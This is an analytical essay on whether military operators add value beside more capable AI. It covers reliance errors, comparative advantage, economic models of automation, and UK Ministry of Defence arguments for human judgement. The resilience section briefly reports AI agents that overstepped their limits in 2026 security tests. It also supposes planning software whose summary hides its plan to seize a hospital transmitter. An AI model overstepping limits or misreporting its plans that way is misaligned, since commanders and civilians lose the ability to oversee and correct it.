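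Fewer than one in ten comparisons can show whether a person and an AI do better together than either does alone, because the rest did not include a test of the AI by itself. A defence trial that reports only that operators did better with the software has the same gap.

### Trusting the machine too much or too little

Over-reliance means accepting the machine's answer when it is wrong and the person would have been right, and under-reliance means rejecting its answer when it is right. A team can do both. In the example with 26 disagreements, suppose the operator gives in on five of the eight contacts he had right and holds out on four of the 18 he had wrong. He corrects three of the machine's mistakes and spoils four of its correct answers, so the team scores 89. He defers to the machine in 19 of the 26 cases, including five in which he was right.

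Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) describe an experiment in which people relied too little on an AI. Participants had to spot fake hotel reviews. They saw the AI's prediction for each review, and sometimes a description of how accurate the AI was on that kind of case. The AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. Participants would have scored 73% by copying every prediction, so they must have rejected more correct predictions than wrong ones.

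The calculation for the radar contacts also applies to the experiment. If errors were independent and participants kept every answer they shared with the AI, they settled about 60% of the disagreements correctly, but needed 69% to match the AI's accuracy.

The same researchers gave people from the same pool a different task, classifying pictures of birds, with the same screen layout and an AI as accurate as the one used for hotel reviews. People alone scored 81% and the team scored 90%. If the person's and the AI's errors were independent, at least one of them was right about roughly 95% of the pictures, so the team captured most of the available gain. People were better at telling a good answer from a bad one with birds than with hotel reviews.

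The 2007 freestyle final is a case of over-reliance outside the laboratory. A team led the 32-processor program into a sharp and unusual line of play. The program kept moving quickly when, in Nickel's view, it needed a long search, and nobody on its side intervened. The team then made a bishop move that relied on giving up a rook for a knight several moves later, which the program had not yet searched deeply enough to find. Two moves later the program found the attack and its side resigned. An operator who had recognised the kind of position might have made the program search for longer. However, interrupting it in every sharp position would have used up time in games that it was winning.

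Training that corrects one of these faults can worsen the other. Telling operators that the software is usually right makes them reject fewer of its correct answers but accept more of its mistakes, and teaching them to question it does the reverse. Knowing where the software fails, as the 2005 winners did with their programs, helps with both. In the 2024 analysis, showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no reliable difference on average. In the 2026 analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, though the experiments that offered them may have differed in other ways.

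### When an operator adds accuracy and when he takes it away

An analyst who checks software's reading of drone video improves accuracy if she has relevant information that the software lacks and overrules it only on that basis. For example, the video may show men carrying crates into a farmhouse, and a patrol may have told her last week that the farmer keeps bees. If she has only the same video and approves every reading, accuracy stays the same, but the unit may believe it has had two independent checks. If the software reads video better than she does and she overrules it whenever she feels sure, the unit will make more mistakes with her than without her.

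The Ministry's other argument for a human check is that it guards against "unanticipated catastrophic error". Rare errors are the hardest to catch without also stopping sound decisions. If one in every 1,000 of a system's decisions to engage is a catastrophic mistake, and an operator recognises 90% of these mistakes but wrongly stops 5% of the sound decisions, he will stop more than 50 sound engagements for each catastrophe he prevents. He will soon learn that his doubts are nearly always unfounded, and may stop acting on them.

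Counting mistakes is a poor way to judge this arrangement, because some do far more harm than others. If stopping an engagement means a minute's delay and another radio call, 50 delays are well worth accepting to save an aircrew. During a missile attack, 50 missed interceptions could kill far more people than shooting down one friendly aircraft. How many missed missiles to accept to save one friendly aircraft is a value judgement. Once a commander has made it, engineers can build the same caution into the software by making it hold fire unless its confidence is very high. The operator improves on that software only if he can tell dangerous engagements from sound ones better than it can.

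A unit could find out whether its operators improve on the software's decisions by running exercises in which the organisers know the right answers. It would record the software's answer, the operator's own answer before seeing the software's, and the final decision. It could then compare the number of mistakes operators corrected with the number of right answers they changed to wrong ones. This takes longer when the software is more accurate. A system that is right 97% of the time makes only about 30 mistakes in 1,000 contacts, so a difference of a few corrections between operators may be due to chance.

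## Dividing work when the machine is better at every task

An operator who never improves on the software's decisions can still be useful if he takes over some of its work. Suppose that premise 2 is false and the machine is better at everything, including judgement. The comparison rule would then give every task to the machine. Economists use a different rule, which goes back to David Ricardo's early nineteenth-century explanation of international trade. Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one makes everything more efficiently, provided each concentrates on the goods in which it has a comparative advantage. The side with the comparative advantage in a task is the one that gives up less other work by doing it, even if the other side does the task better.

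### An hour at the battery

In an hour, the machine at an air-defence battery might be able to assess 12 ambiguous contacts or sort 120 routine ones, while an operator could assess 4 or sort 8. The machine would be three times as fast at assessing and fifteen times as fast at sorting. But in the time each takes to assess one ambiguous contact, the machine could sort ten routine ones and the operator only two. The operator should therefore assess the ambiguous contacts.

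Suppose four ambiguous contacts appear during the hour. If the operator assesses them, the machine can spend the whole hour sorting 120 routine contacts. If they swap tasks, the operator sorts 8 routine contacts. The machine spends 20 minutes on the ambiguous contacts and sorts 80 routine ones in the remaining 40, so the battery sorts only 88.

Suppose a new version of the software can assess 100 contacts an hour but sorts no faster. The machine could sort 1.2 contacts in the time it takes to assess one, while the operator could sort two in the time they take to assess one, so the roles reverse. The machine assesses the ambiguous contacts in under two and a half minutes, and it and the operator together sort about 123 routine ones. The table shows how much machine time an hour of the operator's work saves as the software gets better at assessing.

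| Contacts the machine can assess in an hour | Machine time saved if the operator assesses | Machine time saved if he sorts | Better job for the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 20 minutes | 4 minutes | Assessing |
| 30 | 8 minutes | 4 minutes | Assessing |
| 60 | 4 minutes | 4 minutes | Either |
| 100 | 2.4 minutes | 4 minutes | Sorting |

The reversal depends on the machine improving faster at assessing than at sorting. If it could also sort 1,200 contacts an hour, it could sort 12 in the time it took to assess one. The operator would keep his comparative advantage in assessing and should go on doing it, but an hour of his work would save only 2.4 minutes of machine time, down from 20.

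At the original speeds, the rule gives the same division of labour as the UK documents, without assuming that people have better judgement. But computers were already very good at sorting in 2018, and much of their progress since has been in work that needs judgement, such as legal documents, forecasts and military plans. If this continues, comparative advantage could eventually leave operators with the routine work.

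The rule also gives the operator particular contacts to assess by himself, rather than a final say over all of them. If the machine assesses every contact and the operator then reviews the results, his review may improve the decisions, but it saves no machine time.

### When the operator stops adding anything

The operator's work is valuable here only because the machine has too much to do. An hour with 120 routine contacts and four ambiguous ones requires 80 minutes of machine time, so one machine cannot finish without help. With two machines, the operator would still have a comparative advantage in assessing, but the battery could do the same work without him and have 40 minutes of machine time to spare.

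A commander may be able to replace an operator with a second machine, whereas a country can't replace its trading partner with a copy of itself. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of firms that employ people or AI, finds that people can stay cost-effective beside a more capable AI if their wages reflect their relative productivity and the price of computing, and at least match what they could get elsewhere. The equivalent cost of an operator at the front includes pay, training, food, transport and protection. An operator already there to maintain the launchers can assess contacts in his spare time at little extra cost. Flying someone out just to assess four contacts an hour would be hard to justify if another computer could do it.

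Giving a task to a person sometimes saves very little machine time. In the American planning trial DASH 3, a crew that took over one of the plans would have saved the software less than a minute, and the crew's plan would have been less likely to work than the best tool's plan.

Giving the operator a task that the machine does better also makes sense only if the benefit of freeing the machine outweighs the harm from extra mistakes. Suppose the machine assesses 97% of ambiguous contacts correctly and the operator 80%. If the operator takes over 100 assessments, the machine can sort another 1,000 routine contacts, but the battery makes 17 more mistakes. This is worthwhile only if a mistake does less harm than leaving about 59 routine contacts unsorted. That may be true if the assessment only determines which contacts to watch more closely, but it is very unlikely to be true if a mistake could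 kill a friendly aircrew.

If the machine has no time for a contact, the operator's judgement has to be better than no judgement. If 80% of his answers are right, they are worth acting on as long as a wrong answer does less than four times as much harm as a right one does good. He also has to answer in time. In this example he takes 15 minutes over each contact, but the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about one minute.

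Finally, the tasks have to be separable. Handing over a contact may take work, because the operator needs to know what the radar has seen and which aircraft should be in the area. If the machine takes four minutes to prepare this summary, the operator saves it only one of the five minutes it would have spent on the assessment. In an hour he then saves it four minutes, no more than if he had sorted contacts. The example also treats the speed and quality of the operator's assessments as fixed, but Bainbridge's work suggests they may get worse if he never sorts routine contacts.

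Machines can also displace people by getting better at working with each other. In the *Organizing Intelligence* model, making AI better at individual tasks lowers costs but does not make the best AI firms any larger. Better coordination does make them larger, and in a large enough market even AI with modest skills can then take over most production. Small specialist markets can still support human firms. If the same is true of military units, operators could lose their roles to machines that assess contacts no better than before but pass them to each other more efficiently.

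### What happens as computing power grows

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) applies this reasoning to an extreme case. He assumes that people know how to make computers do every kind of work, though some kinds need far more computing power than others, and that computing power is limited but keeps growing. People still have useful work to do in this economy. An hour of someone's work is worth the computing power it saves, so people should do the work that saves the most, as in the table.

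Restrepo separates "bottleneck" work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from "supplementary" work, which need not. He lists decision-making, logistics and national security among the possible bottlenecks. He concludes that computers will eventually do all bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. He also concludes that some supplementary work may be left entirely to people.

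This seems to contradict Ricardo's principle, which might suggest that people should specialise in some of the essential tasks and machines in the rest. Restrepo's explanation is that the number of people is fixed while computing power grows. If only operators assessed ambiguous contacts, a force that kept buying machines would sort more routine contacts but assess no more ambiguous ones. At some point it would do better to have the machines assess them too. In Ricardo's own example, only one of the two countries had to specialise. A large country may make both goods, and here the machines are the larger side.

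The operator's share of the total output therefore shrinks as machines are added, even if he works as well as ever. If an hour of his work saves 20 minutes of machine time, it adds a third to the capacity of a battery with one machine, but only about 0.3% to that of a force with a hundred. Restrepo finds the same for the whole economy: wages stay above zero, while labour's share of income falls towards zero.

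Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, object that computing power may not become so abundant. The yearly improvement in microprocessors fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018, although graphics chips kept improving for longer. They also cite an estimate that, for some tasks computer vision could already do, employing people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. But they report that better algorithms improved language models between 2014 and 2023 by as much as a 22,000-fold increase in computing power would have. One of their examples of slow progress was a puzzle test on which the best AI had scored only 16%. Scores on its successor, ARC-AGI-3, rose in 2026, which shows how quickly such evidence becomes outdated.

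Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, bases a different objection on the observation that some actions people find effortless, such as handling objects, are much harder for computers than mathematics. In his numerical example, physical work needs ten million times as much computing power as mental work, and computers can take over the mental work after about 11 years but the physical work only after about 92. These dates depend on rough guesses, including that computing power grows by only about 22% a year. But if Bara is right about the general pattern, comparative advantage would leave soldiers to deal with doors, ladders and debris while machines made the judgements.

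*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) shows that an extra person can become worth no more than an extra machine before machines can do everything. In its model, work consists of many small tasks, and advances in technology let machines do increasingly complex ones. An extra person is worth more than an extra machine as long as there is plenty of work that only people can do. As that work shrinks, too many people compete for it, and some return to tasks that machines also do. From then on, an extra person and an extra machine are worth the same.

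When this happens depends on how much machine capacity there is. If machines have the same capacity as people, it happens once they can do half of all tasks. If they have ten times the capacity, it happens at about 91%. In one of Korinek and Suh's illustrations with ten times the capacity, wages rise until machines can do about 80% of tasks and soon afterwards fall by around 85%. More machines therefore help people as long as people must do some of the essential work. If a force allowed only officers to approve strikes, their time would become more valuable as its machines found more targets, whether or not officers were better than machines at approving strikes.

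Korinek and Suh assume in their basic model that a person and a machine are equally productive at every task that machines can do. Neither then has a comparative advantage in any of these tasks, so it makes no difference which of them a person does. At the battery, however, the operator saves five times as much machine time by assessing (20 minutes) as by sorting (four minutes). Allowing for such differences would make people more useful than the model implies, provided that they choose the right tasks, but the operator would still be worth no more than the machine time he saves.

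Korinek and Suh's assumption that work consists of "unchanging atomistic tasks" is harder to defend. They argue that new jobs only recombine old tasks, and that writing prompts for an AI, for example, involves familiar steps such as deciding what one wants and reading the result. The steps may be familiar, but the argument leaves out how doing one task prepares a person for another.

Shortages do not always help people either. A shortage helps operators when machines need the scarce resource and operators do not. Korinek and Suh find that wages fall sooner if production depends on something in fixed supply, such as minerals. Similarly, a battery with eight interceptors can fire only eight times, however many contacts its operators assess.

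### Shortages at the front

Electricity is the clearest example. The UK Ministry of Defence noted in a 2018 footnote that the human brain runs on only 20 watts, and that no computer could provide the same processing power as efficiently. The footnote concerns tasks that are difficult for machines, where a person's low energy use matters most. For narrow tasks the comparison favours the machine, since the AI that beat fighter pilots in simulated combat needed only a tiny, cheap computer. A person also needs food, water, transport and armour, so a fair comparison would count the fuel used to bring all of these to the front.

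In paragraph 2.1 of the same note, the Ministry listed size, weight, power, cost, computing capability and bandwidth among the main constraints on military AI. It said engineers were already overcoming them, and compared the trend with smartphones, which had reached the performance of a supercomputer from ten years earlier. The slowdown that Thompson and colleagues describe gives reason to doubt that chips alone will keep up this pace, though better algorithms might. The Ministry was also writing before large language models, which need far more computing power than the narrow programs of the time. Its forecast is therefore a weak guide to what a vehicle's own computer can run in 2026.

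Limited bandwidth, the amount of data a radio link can carry, usually puts a drone's remote operator at a disadvantage to software on board. The operator needs the whole video to assess it, while the software can send a single line of text. The UK Ministry of Defence gives the example of ordering a drone to watch an area, report enemy units, and otherwise send only a status update every three days. This needs very little bandwidth, but the operator sees almost nothing.

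Jamming can cut off either the operator or the machine, depending on where each is. If the software runs on the drone and the operator sits at a distant base, jamming cuts off the operator. If soldiers at the front rely on a model in a data centre, jamming cuts off the machine, and even a mediocre human assessment becomes valuable. The 2018 note predicted that machines would depend less on continuous control signals as they improved, which would make losing the operator the more common case. It also called for staff to practise working without their systems, but this justifies keeping people in reserve rather than giving them a regular share of the work.

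Large numbers of machines reduce the operator's share of the work further. The Ministry expected AI-driven systems to greatly outnumber people. If one operator controls 80 drones, and the software on each can assess 12 contacts an hour, the drones can assess 960 an hour while the operator assesses 4. More drones also collect more data, and even in 2018 a single flight by a Reaper, a large military drone, produced 20 to 40 laptops' worth. The machines may therefore always have more data to assess, but an operator who makes 0.4% of the assessments will hardly reduce the backlog.

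Cyber operations have fewer of these shortages. In paragraph 2.15, the Ministry wrote that AI used in them can run on the most powerful hardware, with few limits on bandwidth or electricity. A permanent headquarters in Britain also has mains electricity and cable connections, and when software can draft plans so quickly, comparative advantage is a weak reason to give the work to human planners. The argument for giving people work is much stronger for a patrol that has lost its link and has only the batteries it can carry. Yet the UK documents call for people to provide judgement in both cases.

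## Reasons for human judgement that do not depend on skill

Premise 5 is the conclusion that the person should judge and decide. If it rested only on people's skill, a force should drop it wherever machines do better. But the UK documents also give reasons that would apply to an officer of ordinary ability working with an excellent machine: only members of the armed forces can hold command, somebody has to answer for an attack, choices between lives and objectives depend on values, and machines sometimes fail or exceed their orders.

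Depending on which of these reasons applies, the officer may have to understand a plan, be able to refuse it, or only sign it.

### Ninety seconds

Suppose a British commander has 600 soldiers unloading at a port. Two enemy rocket launchers drive into position, one in an open field and the other beside a warehouse. Planning software predicts that they will fire in four minutes. It proposes hitting both with missiles, jamming their radio link and moving the soldiers away from the quay. The missiles take two and a half minutes to arrive, so the commander has 90 seconds to approve the plan. The software estimates a one-in-five chance that six people are working in the warehouse, and predicts that the strike will kill them if they are.

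Suppose also that the plan is better than any her staff could write, and that a year of exercises has given her good reason to believe this. At 240 words a minute she can read about 360 words in the time available, which is enough to read a summary but not to question it. If she rejects the plan because she thinks it contains a mistake, she is probably wrong, since overruling a much more accurate machine rarely improves the result. Any good reason for asking her must therefore depend on something other than her skill as a planner.

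### Authority

The UK Ministry of Defence's 2025 concept uses the NATO definition of command, which covers only members of the armed forces. If ordering an attack requires holding command, no machine may order one, however good its plans are.

The weakness of this argument is that a definition only describes an arrangement that people made and could change. NATO's members could extend the definition to authorised software, so a defender of the current wording has to explain why they should not. The 2025 concept offers little help, because its argument in paragraph 4.5 depends on skill. The Ministry wants authority to go to decision-makers close to the operation because they are likely to know more about it and make "faster and ultimately better decisions". The same argument would favour software that monitors every sensor around the port.

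A better explanation is that British officers hold their authority under a government that answers to Parliament. A minister can remove an officer, a court can try the officer, and voters can remove the minister. If software held command in its own right, however capable it was, nobody in this chain would have decided to attack, and the public would lose part of its control over the use of force.

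However, it does not require a person to make every decision, because commanders routinely delegate. The Ministry expects that forces may sometimes have to devolve some control to a non-military authority (paragraph 1.7). The commander at the port could sign an order in the morning allowing the software to strike any launcher that threatens her soldiers. Her authority would then cover a strike at noon that she knew nothing about.

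Authority therefore requires only a valid order from the right person. If the commander approves the plan after two seconds without reading it, her order is as valid as one she gives after 89 seconds of hard thought. An argument based only on authority gives no reason to object to the "illusion" of a human decision that the UK Ministry of Defence warned about in 2018.

### Responsibility

According to the UK government's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee*, accountability for military effects "can never be delegated to a machine". The reasoning behind this has three premises:

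1. When an attack kills the wrong people, somebody has to answer for it.
2. Only a person can answer, because a machine cannot stand trial or accept blame.
3. It is fair to hold a person to account only for a decision that she understood and could have refused.

If all three are true, the decision belongs to a person who understands the plan and can refuse it. *What does Responsibility mean in the context of AI development for UK Defence?*, a guidance card for people who work on military AI, similarly bases accountability on people being "moral agents", who can act rightly or wrongly.

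The law of armed conflict also places duties on people. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that binds the UK, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to check that the target is military. They must choose weapons and methods that keep harm to civilians as low as feasible, and must not launch an attack they expect to cause excessive harm to civilians.

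The best objection is that a person can answer for an event without having decided it. A ship's captain may answer for a grounding that happened while he was asleep, because he trained the officer on watch and wrote the standing orders. Similarly, a commander could answer for the software because she chose to use it and set its limits. The annex to the Ministry's 2018 note supports this reading, stating that no machine of the narrow-AI era has ethical or legal autonomy because every machine works only after a person has set it a task.

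The comparison with the captain is imperfect because the officer on watch can also be blamed, whereas with software there may be nobody else to blame. Walker and Smeddle wrote in 2024 that it was unclear who takes responsibility for an AI model's errors, and asked how far back in the chain of development the blame would lie after a catastrophe. If the developers, testers and commander all worked carefully and the software still made an unforeseeable mistake, perhaps no one deserves blame.

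Whether this matters depends on what answering for an attack involves. If it means explaining what happened, compensating the victims and preventing a repeat, the Ministry can do all of this without finding a guilty officer, much as it would after a mechanical failure in a well-maintained aircraft. If it means that somebody must deserve punishment, a careful force that uses software will sometimes have nobody who does. Ordering an officer to press a button does not solve this problem, because it only provides someone to punish, as when a US Army board recommended reprimanding a Patriot officer for an engagement that he had not intended to start.

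A further difficulty is that the legal duty to keep civilian harm as low as feasible could become a reason to remove the pause for human approval, if software harmed fewer civilians without it. The Ministry came close to making this point in paragraph 4.22 of the 2018 note, which discusses highly automated weapons that might comply better with the law.

In the time available, the commander in the port case can learn what the missiles will hit, why, and who might die, but she cannot check the one-in-five estimate for the warehouse. When the UK ratified the protocol, it took "feasible" to mean what is practically possible in the circumstances at the time, so she may well meet her legal duty by relying on the software's own checks. But relying on them is reasonable only if she knows how often the software's estimates about occupied buildings have been right, which she has to learn in the months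 before the strike. Much of the responsibility therefore falls on whoever tested the software and accepted it into service.

Her power to refuse is also doubtful. If the software shows her one plan and the alternative is to leave 600 soldiers under rocket fire, she has no real choice. The third premise requires at least one other option that a reasonable commander might pick.

### Values

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the international relations scholar Jon Lindsay argue in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) that greater military reliance on AI makes people more important in war. Their earlier essay, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), explains the reasoning most clearly. It divides a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, which includes recognising a launcher in a photograph as well as forecasting when it will fire. Judgement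 means saying how much each possible outcome is worth.

This use of "judgement" is narrower than the Ministry's. It covers only one of the four senses, the weighing of values, and leaves assessment and forecasting to machines. Machines that assess a situation better than people therefore do not undermine the argument.

When bread becomes cheaper, people buy more butter to go with it. Goldfarb and Lindsay hold that prediction and judgement are related in the same way. If software makes predictions easier to produce, a force will make far more of them, and somebody has to judge what the outcomes are worth. A headquarters that once heard about one launcher a day might hear about 40, and would then have to decide what to risk to destroy each one. For Goldfarb and Lindsay, the central act of command is to set the objectives and the limits, such as rules of engagement. Lindsay (2024), in *The More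 Dismal Science*, ranks the decision about what is worth killing and dying for highest.

They also sort military tasks by the data available and the difficulty of the judgement. Logistics has good data and clear goals, so it suits machines, while strategy and command have neither and suit people. Intelligence and planning have plenty of data but difficult judgements, so they suit teams of people and machines. Automation is risky where goals are clear but data are poor, as in some targeting. Software that copes better with sparse data would change the part of this scheme that concerns data, but not the part that concerns judgement.

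Goldfarb and Lindsay acknowledge that if someone can state in advance what to do in each situation, one act of judgement can govern thousands of automated decisions. A hospital can do this for a diagnosis with one clear treatment, but not for diabetes or depression, where the right treatment varies with the patient. So as machines make prediction easier, there may be fewer human judgements, made by fewer and more senior people. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb found in an economic model that prediction and judgement are complements only as long as judgement is not too difficult. In complex environments, the effect of better prediction on the importance of judgement depends largely on whether it makes automated decisions possible.

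A more serious objection is that a machine could work out the commander's values. Software could show her a few hundred pairs of outcomes, such as losing a vehicle or delaying an attack by a day, record her choices, and estimate the weights that best explain them. It could then estimate which plan she would prefer in a case she has never seen. This is a prediction by Goldfarb and Lindsay's definition, because it fills in missing information about what she would choose. Machines could then also do the part of the decision that they reserve for people.

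The idea is much older than machine learning. *JUDGE* (Miller, Kaplan and Edwards, 1967) describes a system for sending aircraft to support troops on the ground when there were too few aircraft for every request. People judged the value of destroying each target. The computer combined these values with the chance of success, the number of sorties left and the time until more became available, and decided whether to send an aircraft. In a wargame with experienced military participants, the system gained considerably more expected value than a simulation of the existing method, which the researchers attributed to giving the calculations to the computer. The experiment shows that a machine can pursue people's stated values better than they can themselves, but not that those values were good.

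There are three replies to the objection:

- The commander may have no preference for the software to find. If she has never had to weigh warehouse workers against her own soldiers, she may form a view only by facing the choice.
- Past choices include mistakes. If she was harsher when she was tired, the software will learn the harshness as though she had meant it.
- A correct prediction of a choice does not carry the same weight as the choice. Nobody would cancel an election because a pollster had predicted the result exactly.

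The election example is the most persuasive of these, but it persuades because voting gives a government its authority. If a machine can reliably predict the commander's preferences, the argument from values depends on the argument from authority. The first two replies are convincing on their own only when the predictions are unreliable or the choice is new.

At the port, the commander's values matter more than the software's summary suggests. The staff could not write a better plan, but a plan is only better by some measure, and somebody had to choose the measure. Suppose the software had shown her these options:

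| Option | Soldiers expected to die | Civilians expected to die |
|---|---|---|
| Strike both launchers | 4 | 1.2 |
| Strike only the launcher in the field | 15 | 0 |
| Strike neither, and warn the port | 26 | 0 |

Striking both launchers saves 11 more soldiers than striking one, but kills 1.2 more civilians on average. It is the better plan unless she counts a civilian's death as more than about nine times as bad as a soldier's. The law does not set such a ratio, but any choice between the first two rows implies one. She could make this choice in 90 seconds without understanding jamming or missile flight times. If the software shows her only the first row, it has already applied a ratio, and she may not know it.

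The commander could also tell the software in the morning how much risk to civilians she will accept. An enemy who knew the limit could then exploit it by parking every launcher beside a warehouse. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect this kind of response, since an opponent who cannot beat the machine's predictions has a strong incentive to change the problem or attack the judgement behind them. The commander would need to revise her limit when this happened.

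### Resilience

The 2025 concept also calls for people to provide resilience in case the technology fails. In 2018 the Ministry warned that conventionally programmed systems become more fragile as they grow more complex, and that when they fail "they will collapse". Staff whose plans are only half as good as the software's would still be valuable if the software is sometimes unavailable and a poor plan is then better than none.

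Staff will only stay good at planning if they keep doing it. Skill fade is the loss of an ability through lack of use, and Bainbridge described it in the operators of automated plants. A staff that used to write 200 plans a year and now approves 200 written by software is no longer practising the skill the force relies on, and officers who join later will never have learned it. Approving plans is poor practice for writing them, because a person can learn to recognise a sensible plan without learning how to write one.

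The remedy is to practise without the software. If the staff did this on one day in ten, they would still write about 20 plans a year. They should do it mainly in exercises, because their plans would be worse than the software's and using them in a real operation could kill people. The Ministry's 2018 advice to automate "whilst retaining understanding of the processes being automated" (paragraph 4.4) would need a routine like this to have any effect. None of this requires the commander at the port to approve the software's plan. If the software fails after 40 seconds, the soldiers will depend on a rehearsed drill, such as clearing the quay when the alarm sounds.

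The fallback also has to survive whatever disabled the software. The 2025 concept calls for a simple, highly resilient military messaging system as the "last system standing". It would include a non-repudiation facility to prevent people from later denying that they sent an order, which would also help to establish who is accountable.

People can also act as a check on a machine that is working well but not keeping to its orders. The AI agents that acted against real people and organisations during security tests in 2026 were very capable, which made them more dangerous. A commander can stop such a system without being the better planner, as long as she notices that it has gone outside its limits and is able to halt it. The software's record in exercises is good evidence of its planning skill, but much weaker evidence that it will keep to its orders in a real operation.

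The summary she reads comes from the software she is supposed to be checking. Suppose the software is going to jam the radio link by taking over a hospital's transmitter. The summary might leave out the transmitter, and she would then have no reason to object. An effective check needs a separate source of information, enough time to look and the power to stop the machine, but at the port she has only the power to stop it.

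Simpler software could do part of this job faster than she can. A separate program in the missile launcher could block any target outside an approved area, without getting tired or hurried. But it could enforce only the limits that someone had written down, and in the British security tests the agents broke a limit that nobody had spelled out. Recognising that kind of breach is a better use of people, provided that they examine what the software did step by step. Reviewers could do this before the force starts using the software and regularly afterwards, but they could not do it in 90 seconds.

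### What current policy asks for

The commander's software falls under the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024), which explicitly covers tools for developing courses of action. In 2025 the ministry described JSP 936 as the principal policy framework for adopting AI safely and responsibly. The cover note bases the policy on "meaningful human control (and therefore human responsibility and accountability)", which people exercise through "context-appropriate human involvement".

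The word "therefore" makes responsibility follow from control. An officer who approves a plan that she could neither understand nor refuse has little control, so by the Ministry's reasoning her signature is a weak basis for holding her responsible. On this point the policy requires more than the argument from authority does.

The wording is less demanding about when control takes place. A footnote calls for human involvement from a system's design to its use, and the cover note says the right amount depends on context. The Ministry could therefore count careful testing, a limit on civilian harm that the commander set that morning, and her power to halt the software as meaningful control, even if she did not approve each strike. It could also decide that a strike near an occupied building needs her approval every time. The cover note says the Ministry will not list acceptable and unacceptable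 systems, because compliance depends on how a system does something, not on what it does.

The policy also separates what people "must" do from what they "should" do, which is good practice but not compulsory. Human responsibility for a system must be clearly established, and "relevant individuals" must have an appropriate understanding of it and its outputs. "Relevant individuals" could mean the commander, or also the engineers and legal advisers who approved the software.

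Paragraph 42 covers software that advises an operator, as the planning software does at the port. The Ministry says that other sources of information, and their origins, should be identified to show how much the AI may influence the operator's decision. This comes close to the independent information that the commander would need to check the software or take real responsibility for the strike. But the paragraph says only that this "should" be done, so a team could decide that a 90-second decision leaves no time for a second source and still comply with the policy.
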